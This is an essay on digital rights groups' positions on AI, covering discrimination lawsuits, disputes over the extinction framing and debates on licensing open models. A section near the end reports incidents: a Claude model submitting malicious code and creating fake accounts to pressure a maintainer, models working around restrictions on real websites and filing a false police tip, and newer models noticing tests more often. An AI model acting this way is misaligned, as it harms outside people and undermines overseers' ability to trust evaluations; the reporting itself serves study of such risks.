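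Finding such bias in a private company's software was harder. Civil rights groups had long tested landlords and employers by sending two similar people of different races to ask for the same flat or job. Bhandari and Goodman (2016) explained in *ACLU Challenges Computer Crimes Law That is Thwarting Research on Discrimination Online* that doing this online requires false profiles, multiple accounts and automated copying of results. Websites' terms of service often forbid all of these, and the Justice Department read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as making it a crime to break those terms, so a company could make such testing illegal through its own terms.

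The ACLU sued in June 2016 on behalf of academics and a media organisation, arguing that the Act violated the First Amendment. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* describes the rulings that followed. In March 2018 the court found that the Act didn't cover most of what the plaintiffs wanted to do, but let them challenge the ban on creating fictitious accounts on job sites. Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, pursued that challenge. In March 2020 the judge ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act, which made the constitutional claim moot.

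EFF welcomed the *Sandvig* ruling as a victory for algorithmic accountability, but it was only one judge's reading of the Act, so the ACLU appealed. The ACLU dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court decided in *Van Buren v. United States*, in June 2021, that the Act doesn't apply to people who misuse a computer system they are entitled to use. Researchers then had much less reason to fear prosecution, though a website could still close their accounts.

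### The Toronto Declaration

Access Now and Amnesty International led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration and launched it on 16 May 2018 at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it at once, according to Access Now (2018).

The *Toronto Declaration: Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems* relies on existing international law, which defines discrimination by its "purpose or effect", so intent need not be proved, as in an American disparate-impact case. Under the declaration, governments must not use tools that lead to discriminatory outcomes, and should not use systems that nobody can properly scrutinise for high-risk decisions. Companies should look for risks such as unrepresentative data, correct the discrimination they find and submit risky systems to independent audits.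 If they can't reduce the risk enough, they should not deploy the system in that setting. Victims of discrimination should have a remedy.

Access Now described this framework as legally binding, but that is true only of the treaties behind it, not of the Declaration. Even the treaties mainly bind states, so the Declaration uses "obligations" for governments and "responsibilities" for companies. The Declaration gave campaigners a common standard for many countries, but someone rejected by an automated system would still need a national law and a court to challenge the decision.

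### Facebook's advertisements

The Facebook cases produced results that an outsider could check. ProPublica, a news organisation, had bought housing advertisements on Facebook that excluded African Americans and Jews from their audience. Between 2016 and 2018, civil rights groups, a trade union and individual users brought five legal actions over advertising for housing, jobs and credit. The ACLU represented women and the Communications Workers of America in one action over job advertisements.

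Facebook settled all five cases in March 2019. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), it agreed to create a separate portal for these ads, where advertisers couldn't target people by age, gender or ZIP code, or choose an area with a radius of less than 15 miles. A tool for finding people who resembled existing customers could no longer use those traits either. Facebook also agreed to let the plaintiffs test the new system. According to the ACLU's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices* (2019), Facebook paid nearly $3 million in three of the cases, and complaints against more than 70 employers remained open.

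The new rules restricted what advertisers could choose, but Facebook's software still selected which eligible users saw an advertisement. It runs an auction for each available slot and values each advertisement at roughly the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will click, plus a quality score. If men have clicked more often on construction jobs, the software will estimate a higher chance of a click for men and show them more advertisements for them, even if the employer wants to reach everyone.

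Researchers at Northeastern, including Mislove, and at the non-profit Upturn bought job advertisements with identical targeting to measure who saw them. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying*, Brody (2025) reports that the ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female.

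In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the delivery of housing advertisements. Meta settled and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. It also built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the demographic make-up of the people eligible to see an advertisement with that of the people who saw it, counted in views. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's shares of the two audiences. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but men get 40% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers bids to reduce the variance. To do this, Meta infers race from surnames and ZIP codes, which shows how well they predict race.

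Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's correction from outside the company by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the correction on for one of each pair. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it, a clear success by the settlement's measure. But the corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. For one advertisement they examined more closely, both groups saw less of it in four of six comparisons. Splitting the budget equally between groups did better for everyone, so the loss came from Meta's design and wasn't necessary for fairness.

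Meta had also volunteered to apply the correction to job and credit advertisements. Imana and colleagues found that it made little difference there, although they tested only one advertisement, on three audiences.

In a newer case, the Equal Rights Center, represented by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, alleges that Meta steers for-profit colleges' advertisements towards Black users and public universities' advertisements towards white users. In July 2025 a court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss the case, but it hasn't yet decided whether the allegations are true. Meta says it shows people what is most relevant to them. Brody, who used to lead the team behind the case, responds by citing a 1950 ruling against segregated railway dining cars, in which the Supreme Court said that it doesn't help a passenger who is refused service to know that people like him are served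 on average.

### Fix the system or forbid it

Meta's correction is an example of debiasing, which is changing a system's data, model or outputs until the results satisfy some measure of fairness. By 2021 EDRi thought EU policymakers were relying too much on debiasing, and it commissioned *Beyond Debiasing* (Balayn and Gürses, 2021) to examine the idea. The report carries a notice that it is not an EDRi position, but in the foreword Sarah Chander of EDRi endorsed its main criticism and called for "red lines", meaning bans on some uses of AI.

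Part of the objection is mathematical, since a system generally can't satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people and make no mistakes in either group. But it would approve the second group at 75% of the first group's rate, below the 80% that a four-fifths test requires. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to reject some people who would repay or lend to some who wouldn't. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and the repayment rates may reflect past discrimination.

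Balayn and Gürses object that debiasing leaves this decision to the company that sells the system. Meta's record partly supports their objection. Its correction met the target negotiated by the Justice Department but did little where Meta could set its own target. Yet the housing result shows that a technical fix can work when a court enforces a numerical target and outsiders can check it.

Chander also argues that most of the harm comes from how a system is used in an already unequal society. Debiasing doesn't address that harm, just as better accuracy doesn't settle the objection to police face searches. Debiasing could even add to the harm, since making a face search more accurate for a minority might require collecting more images of that minority's faces. Balayn and Gürses warn against increasing surveillance of vulnerable people in the name of debiasing.

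Bans also have drawbacks. If an employer gives up a biased screening tool, managers with their own prejudices will read the applications, and their decisions are harder to test. It makes most sense to ban uses that would be wrong even if the software were perfect, and to repair or replace software that does a legitimate job badly. The Toronto Declaration had already allowed for both approaches, and the ACLU has pursued both, seeking bans on police face searches and new rules for Facebook's advertisements.

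### One applicant and three laws

On 19 March 2025 the ACLU, its Colorado affiliate, the non-profit law firm Public Justice and another firm filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which sells automated video interviews. They represented D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for Intuit during several tax seasons, earned a bonus every year and helped lead a team of about 400. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion.

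According to the ACLU, D.K. had already warned Intuit that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. She asked for a human captioner. Intuit told her that the software had subtitles, but she couldn't find a way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's error-prone automatic captions. Intuit rejected her, and later feedback advised her to "practice active listening". The company had reason to know about the problem, because its own software had once marked her down for straying from a customer-service script after misinterpreting her accent.

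The complaint doesn't establish that a machine scored D.K.'s interview. It states that HireVue's platform can transcribe and score answers automatically, and cites the feedback's generic wording and sender address as signs that the feedback was automated. But the claim about captions doesn't depend on how Intuit judged her answers. If Intuit refused her a reasonable accommodation, it may have broken the Americans with Disabilities Act either way.

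That Act is one of three laws in the complaint, along with Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act and Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race. The Title VII claim rests on disparate impact, a theory the federal government has been abandoning. An executive order of April 2025 told the EEOC to drop such claims from its enforcement work, and Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says this makes it hard for the agency to investigate hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that employers should be liable for disparate impact only when a practice suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that they need show only that the practice is rational or helpful. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, according to Appel's *FTC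 pares back disparate impact* (2026).

The EEOC also plans to rescind its 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Workers could still sue under Title VII without the guidelines, but they would have less help from the government.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the guidelines push employers to make decisions by race. An employer who fears a ratio of 0.67 could raise it by favouring applicants from one group, which Title VII also forbids. But the traditional rules give employers a lawful alternative, since they can keep a test that measures something the job needs. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) makes whether the test does so the central question for any automated screen. Burrows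 chaired the EEOC until 2025 and is listed as a speaker at the ACLU's second annual AI summit. If the opinion prevails, a hiring model that nobody meant to be biased will be very hard to challenge under federal law, and state laws like the Colorado statute in D.K.'s complaint will matter more.

D.K.'s case shows how specific the ACLU's approach had become since its general principles of 2014. The complaint identifies who was harmed, which decision harmed her and which laws it may have broken. EFF also focuses on specific decisions, but it proposes a procedural remedy. In its March 2025 comments, it asked federal agencies to give public notice and invite comment before adopting automated tools that help decide people's rights or benefits, as they would before changing eligibility rules. It was also worried by reports that the administration would use AI to help decide which federal workers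 kept their jobs.

The ACLU of New Jersey's *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Our Civil Rights* (25 September 2026) applies the same approach to job and loan applications, policing and school surveillance. One of its examples is a township that reportedly spent almost $60,000 of opioid settlement money on licence-plate readers. It argues that companies' talk of the "world-ending potential of their own products" distracts from the inequality that AI is already making worse. It doesn't discuss licences for frontier models.

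A licensing board would struggle to answer the ACLU's questions before a model's release, because there are no selection rates to compare until an employer uses the model to screen applicants. This is a good reason to regulate uses, but early testing still has value. The HireVue complaint cites research that found racial and disability bias in language models, and researchers can run such tests before anyone has lost a job.

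## Why they doubt the extinction framing

On 30 May 2023 more than 350 people who worked on AI, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat possible human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The non-profit Center for AI Safety organised the statement. It became the best-known expression of the extinction framing, which presents AI policy as chiefly a matter of preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

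Two Amnesty International staff members soon responded to the extinction warning in *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence*. They did not deny that AI might cause extinction, but they saw a "brutal double irony" because the people warning about the end of civilisation were building the technology and also had the power to make it benefit humanity. They wanted AI companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for the ways a product could hurt people, disclosing them and fixing them.

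Other critics go further, and they often treat four separate claims as one: that the risk is speculative, that talking about it draws attention away from present harms, that the talk benefits AI companies, and that it gives authority to the people who build the systems. Only the first is about whether AI could kill everyone, so someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept the other three.

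### Whether the risk is too speculative

Access Now has made the boldest version of this claim. In *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, which appears to date from late 2024, it complains of "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize". It gives no argument for this prediction.

EFF was more careful in its March 2025 comments. It called catastrophic outcomes "speculative" and "long-term" but didn't say they would never happen. It suggested that policymakers considering rules on generative AI ask whether the harm is documented and whether the rule would reduce it. Both questions are hard to answer about something that hasn't happened yet, so this test favours rules against familiar harms even if an unfamiliar one would be much worse.

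AlgorithmWatch has the most developed argument. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously. They object to reasoning that multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size, so that those risks outweigh everything else. As an invented example, suppose a project would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that 10^16 people will live in the future if humanity survives. The expected gain is 10^-6 × 10^16, or 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, the project would take priority over a hospital or a law against discrimination. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the expected gain would still be 10 million lives.

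Loi and colleagues reject both the probabilities and the values that are multiplied to estimate the expected harm of extinction. They argue that the probabilities are researchers' opinions about an unprecedented event, but the calculation treats them like observed frequencies, such as the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. They also argue that human rights aren't quantities, so benefits to future people, however many, can't make up for violating the rights of someone alive now.

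They also suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model, though they concede that it would take empirical research to show this. Human rights abuses could weaken democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating against a global threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as AI with the wrong goals.

I think their argument works well against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, but much less well against worrying about extinction. If there were a 1% chance of AI killing everyone alive today, the expected death toll would be about 80 million, so preventing it would be a priority even for someone who didn't count future generations. The remaining disagreement is about whether 1% is anywhere near right. Loi and colleagues are correct that nobody can measure this probability, but that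 doesn't mean it's small. Governments have spent decades preparing for nuclear war between superpowers, though one has never happened.

The national ACLU appears to have published no argument against the extinction framing itself. The closest is *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025), in which Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the ACLU, dismissed "speculative musings about AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level abilities). Stanley thinks it matters more whom AI will empower. If a few companies controlled the models everybody used, they could filter what people learn and monitor what they ask. Stanley doesn't mention extinction, and says the question of power would matter "all the more" if the technology improved rapidly.

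### Whether it distracts from present harms

In the same comments to the National Science Foundation, EFF said that a focus on speculative catastrophes draws attention away from harms "directly before us". A joint statement in Le Monde, *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025), called future existential risks "a distraction" from what AI already does to vulnerable people. EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch signed it. EDRi doesn't seem to have made the argument in its own statement.

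The claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms assumes that attention is limited, so that more of it for extinction leaves less for discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether public concern works this way in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online experiments (with the analysis fixed in advance) on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how much various risks concerned them.

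The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. They were much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide between risks.

But the experiments measured public concern just after people had read some headlines, not how legislators spend their time, what newspapers print or what foundations fund. Time, news space and money are limited. A committee with time for one AI bill this year has to choose a subject, even if its members worry about several risks.

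The critics' best example of an institution getting this wrong is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Access Now and Amnesty, signed an open letter that said the summit focused too much on speculation about remote risks. The letter contrasts those risks with being fired by an algorithm or profiled for a loan because of your postcode. Its organisers give the text in Cantwell-Corn (2023), *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

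In a more specific complaint, quoted by Amnesty International UK, Amnesty's Damini Satija said that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had promoted AI for catching benefit fraudsters only a week earlier, despite research showing that such systems discriminate. So a government could hold a summit on AI safety while overlooking a danger in its own use of AI. But this doesn't show that talk of extinction made Sunak less careful.

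Loi and colleagues look for the effect in money and staff. They report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to research on AI safety. Its fellowship programme placed a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this direct institutional influence. It shows access, but to show distraction they would need to identify something the senators dropped or neglected as a result.

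Some evidence also counts against the distraction claim. Talk of extinction was at its height in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, yet the Act's list of prohibitions grew, and the Blumenthal-Hawley outline of the same year included facial recognition. This doesn't disprove the claim, because nobody knows what either text would have looked like without the talk of extinction. But it makes the strong version, that one subject simply displaces the other, hard to believe.

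### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, makes the fullest case that talk of extinction serves the AI industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence about smoking by asking for more research, and argues that AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers to make the present ones look small. In March 2023, while the EU was working on a law that threatened AI companies' profits, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives observed it. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United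 States.

Kayser-Bril relies mainly on timing, and doesn't think a secret plan is the most likely explanation. But timing can't show whether an executive found a useful story or became frightened. Kayser-Bril also points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe. That comparison can support either side, because if companies normally hide their dangers, one that advertises them may be sincere.

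Warnings of extinction could benefit an AI company as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. They can also justify rules that only large companies can afford, which is why EFF worries about aggressive regulation of general-purpose tools. Loi and colleagues add that a company loses nothing by warning of extinction, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to collect them if it doesn't.

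It was easier to dismiss warnings of extinction as advertising before June 2026, when the Trump administration began restricting some releases. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, according to McKay's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* (2026). An executive who only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to ask for that. But a slowdown that bound every competitor would put Anthropic at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone, and McKay noted that none of Amodei's three proposed steps would slow development much by itself.

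According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development.

All of this is a reason to give less weight to what executives say about their own products, but it isn't evidence that the products are safe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, also signed the extinction statement. Neither was running an AI company, so critics who want to dismiss their warnings need a different explanation for them.

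### Whether the builders end up in charge

Even if the warnings are sincere and correct, they can give AI companies more influence over policy. When a danger seems highly technical, officials consult people who understand the technology, and most of those people work for the companies that sell it. The open letter of 2023 complained that frontier systems came from "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", and that the workers and communities AI already affected had been "marginalised". Kayser-Bril makes the stronger accusation that talking about future risks allowed the companies to argue that only they could control what they had made.

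Loi and colleagues suggest that preventing extinction looks like a neutral technical task because almost everyone agrees extinction would be bad, while deciding who should get a loan or a welfare payment is obviously political. If preventing extinction becomes the main subject of AI policy, officials can leave more of that policy to experts and avoid arguing about who gains and who loses. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, an essay by human rights advocates, proposes mandatory consultation with marginalised groups throughout an AI system's life.

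This seems to me the most persuasive of the four arguments, but it is a stronger case against self-regulation than against licensing. A licensing board like the one Salvador designed would take authority away from the developer. The argument would apply to such a board if companies supplied its experts or wrote its tests. So someone who distrusts AI companies might support licensing for the same reason others give for doubting the extinction framing.

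### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They don't speak for any digital rights group, but they supply much of what those groups' shorter statements leave out. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic new policies. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

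Narayanan and Kapoor's first reason is that they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, which leaves time to notice failures and correct them. Developing a better AI method, building a product that uses it and getting organisations to adopt that product are separate steps, and each takes time. If a model could diagnose an illness as well as a doctor, somebody would still have to turn it into a product that hospitals can use, and the hospitals would then have to change how their staff work. Rapid progress in what models can do doesn't refute this argument, because adoption can lag well behind invention.

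They also think people will stay in control, and that a growing share of human work will be supervising AI. On misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its makers intended, they argue that nobody would give a system power over important decisions until it had worked reliably on less important ones. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at that earlier stage.

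Misuse is different, because the model may be working as designed. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. This is close to EFF's advice to regulate uses and harden insecure systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general approach resilience. They see licences for building powerful models as part of the opposite approach, which tries to limit who has the technology, and they warn that drastic measures of this kind would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

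For anyone worried about extinction, the weakness of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is that it describes what they consider the median outcome and doesn't give probabilities. A reader could accept that outcome as the most likely future and still think there was a 5% chance of disaster. People insure their houses even though most never burn down. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that drastic precautions do harm too, such as increasing inequality, but deciding whether the precautions are worth that harm requires some idea of how likely disaster is.

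Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change. He argued that adoption was already fast, because doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. He also objected to setting risks aside as speculative, arguing that waiting for evidence makes sense when people can survive the first failure and learn from it, but not when that failure could be extinction.

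Narayanan and Kapoor then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several of the forecasters. They all agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. So they disagree much more about when such systems will exist than about whether they would be dangerous.

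### When models acted outside their tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its safeguards against hacking. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the case that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said no harm had resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model didn't attack less often after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, although it often called such an attack harmful when the researchers asked about it separately.

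On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam, but nobody detected and reported the incident for two months.

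A third incident is less informative. CalMatters' opinion article *California will need more than a ‘kill switch’* (2026) mentions a cyber attack in which hundreds of AI agents participated. A reprint, Santa Monica Daily Press' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), refers to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents' involvement alone doesn't show that anyone lost control of them, because somebody may have told them to attack.

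The British test and Anthropic's findings show that AI systems have affected outsiders in ways that the people running them did not intend, and in Philadelphia nobody noticed for weeks. By EFF's own standard, this kind of harm is now documented. Ignorance also doesn't seem to explain the attack on the software project, since the model could often recognise that such behaviour was harmful. It would be unreasonable to keep calling every loss of control science fiction.

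Extinction is a much bigger claim, because a system would have to keep operating while people tried to stop it, obtain the resources it needed, and be able to kill people everywhere. None of these incidents came close. The model in the British test was also running without protections that ordinary users would have encountered. Anthropic responded to its findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so it still had the control that mattered most.

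Narayanan and Kapoor could describe all this as normal. Engineers found a fault and changed their procedures, and newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute repeated the scenario. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misalignment assumes that a system's faults will appear in unimportant jobs before anyone gives it an important one. The incidents don't refute that assumption, but they make it look less safe.

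### Whether the groups changed their language

The British and Anthropic reports are recent, so most of the groups' statements predate them. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order to speed up oversight of AI, pursue independent safety audits and advance an emergency "kill switch", according to *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026).

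EFF responded the same day. In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) welcomed the order as an opportunity for a conversation about AI's potential harms. They wrote that the most immediate concerns were not "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence" but harms that were already happening, such as biased decisions about employment. EFF had ranked its priorities the same way in March 2025, in less dismissive language. The 2026 claim is only about which concerns are most immediate, so it can be true even if a rogue system is possible later.

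Access Now's language became milder. Its *Oral Statement* (2026), delivered at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in July, covers surveillance, military AI and the need for poorer countries to build their own technical capacity. It doesn't mention extinction or repeat the claim that such risks will never materialise, but it was a short speech in a session about human rights, so the omission may mean nothing. Access Now also called AI "a governable technology", a view that Narayanan and Kapoor share.

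On 15 September the national ACLU cited AI leaders' warnings of catastrophic risks, without disputing them, as a reason for Congress not to let companies seek waivers from existing rules. Its priorities appear unchanged, and it has described its second annual AI summit as being about civil rights and democracy.

Some groups passed on or partly accepted the extinction warnings. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* reported that industry insiders were demanding treaties and a global licensing regime for superintelligence, though this doesn't mean the group endorsed those demands.

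Fight for the Future is an American digital rights group known for its campaigns against surveillance. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, said that people can't really trust anything AI executives say, but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. Greer called unregulated AI an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself", and wanted Congress to pass strict rules, as long as they didn't undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

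## The objection that licences protect large companies and close off open models

Greer's two worries, that licensing would entrench the largest companies and undermine open-source models, were already central to EFF's case against it in 2023. EFF made that case most plainly in its *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper it wrote for Congress that July. It thought licensing would carry serious risks for small businesses, researchers and anyone else outside a large corporation, and that a commission with the power to grant licences "would likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech". EFF also opposed blanket limits on computing power, which it expected to harm innovation and be nearly impossible to enforce. It didn't explain how licensing would hand AI to the biggest companies, but the reasoning isn't hard to infer.

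### Who can afford a licence

Much of the cost of applying for a licence is about the same for companies of any size. Suppose it is $2 million per model. A developer with a $100 million training budget would hardly notice the extra 2%, but one with a $5 million budget would face an extra 40% and might give up.

Delay also favours large companies. During a six-month review, a large company can cover its costs with revenue from its other products, while a start-up has to keep paying salaries out of its investors' money.

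If only models that cost more than $100 million to train need a licence, the $5 million developer pays nothing. On direct costs, EFF's prediction is therefore a weak objection to a licence with a high threshold, and a stronger one to the Blumenthal-Hawley outline, which had no threshold.

But if the law sets the threshold in operations and the price of computing halves every two years (another invented figure), a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years, and much smaller companies will need a licence. A threshold in dollars avoids that, but it exempts any cheap model as capable as today's expensive ones. The regulator then has to choose between licensing small developers, as EFF feared, and leaving dangerous models unlicensed.

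A growing company would also have to get a licence just as it became a serious rival to the leaders. This seems a smaller problem, since a company that can raise $100 million for computing can probably raise another $2 million for compliance. The agency would do more damage than this cost if it decided slowly or treated a newcomer's evidence more sceptically than that of a company it knows.

### Small developers who build on other people's models

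A threshold gives less protection to the many small developers who never train a large model. They download open weights and fine-tune them, training the model a little further on new examples. CDT (2024) described several such projects in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. One group fine-tuned Meta's Llama into a chatbot called Vicuna for around $300, and it did well against ChatGPT in preliminary tests.

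Vicuna's developers built it by adapting Meta's Llama. They would not need a licence themselves, but if Meta needed one to publish Llama and couldn't get it, Vicuna's developers would have no model to adapt.

A licensing agency could easily refuse to license an open model, because it would want to know what happens after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and respond to it. CDT gave the example of Microsoft, which changed its filters after people used its image generator to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift. A publisher of open weights can't change the filters on copies that other people run on their own computers.

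Testing a model's weights before publication gives only limited assurance of safety, because users can alter them afterwards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised this problem in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of the state's safety bill. According to leaked specifications that may not be entirely reliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI has said that its models' behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety when others could modify it so much.

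CDT answered that the safeguards on closed models are fragile too. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on fewer than 100 harmful examples and largely broke the safeguards of both. This is a fair point against treating closed models as safe, but OpenAI can screen its customers' fine-tuning data or stop offering fine-tuning, and Meta can't do either once people have the weights.

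A licence that requires the developer to control later use bans open weights, even if the statute never mentions them. An agency could ask the easier question of whether the model would be dangerous with its safeguards removed. Open developers could pass that test for as long as the answer was no.

A ban on open weights would hinder research that these groups care about. CDT described research that found covert racial bias in language models. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to suggest a death sentence when a defendant's statement was in African American English. The researchers couldn't run all their tests on GPT-4 because they could see only part of what the model had calculated through OpenAI's interface. With open weights, they could examine all of the model's calculations.

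EFF also argued in its 2023 framework that closed systems are much harder to audit, "even for government regulators". But Salvador's proposed agency would have full access to the weights, so its officials could audit a closed model thoroughly. Outside researchers would have no right to that access, and civil liberties groups have good reason not to want the government to be the only auditor.

CDT also acknowledged that openness doesn't guarantee competition. Google's open-source phone operating system and browser helped other manufacturers compete with Apple and Microsoft, but they made Google more powerful too.

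### The marginal risk test

CDT's main contribution was a way of deciding when openness is too dangerous. It asked NTIA to consider the marginal risk of an open model, meaning the harm it would add to what people can already do with closed models, the internet and smaller models that are hard to contain. For a given kind of attack,

marginal risk = (chance of an attack if the developer publishes the model) − (chance if it doesn't).

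If, to use invented figures, the chance of a biological attack in some year were 1% without the model and 1.1% with it, the marginal risk would be 0.1 percentage points. To estimate the real figures, an analyst has to specify the threat, estimate how likely it already is and how good existing defences are, and find evidence of what the model changes. The estimate should also include new defences, because an open model may help the people trying to stop an attack.

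In early 2024, CDT concluded that nobody had yet made an adequate case that existing or imminent open models posed a substantial added risk. RAND had asked teams to play terrorists planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference between their plans. OpenAI ran a similar experiment with GPT-4 and found mild improvements that were not statistically significant. CDT added that the main obstacles to such an attack are materials and logistics, so controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more good than controls on models.

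This reading of the evidence was reasonable, but the evidence was thin. A result that isn't significant may mean only that the experiment was too small to detect a real effect. Both experiments also used models that are now several generations old, and CDT itself expected newer ones to be better at finding and exploiting software flaws. On hacking, at least, its 2024 description of the threat as "under-evidenced" is out of date. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Those models were closed, so the incidents show what such systems can do, but not how much publishing them would add to the threat.

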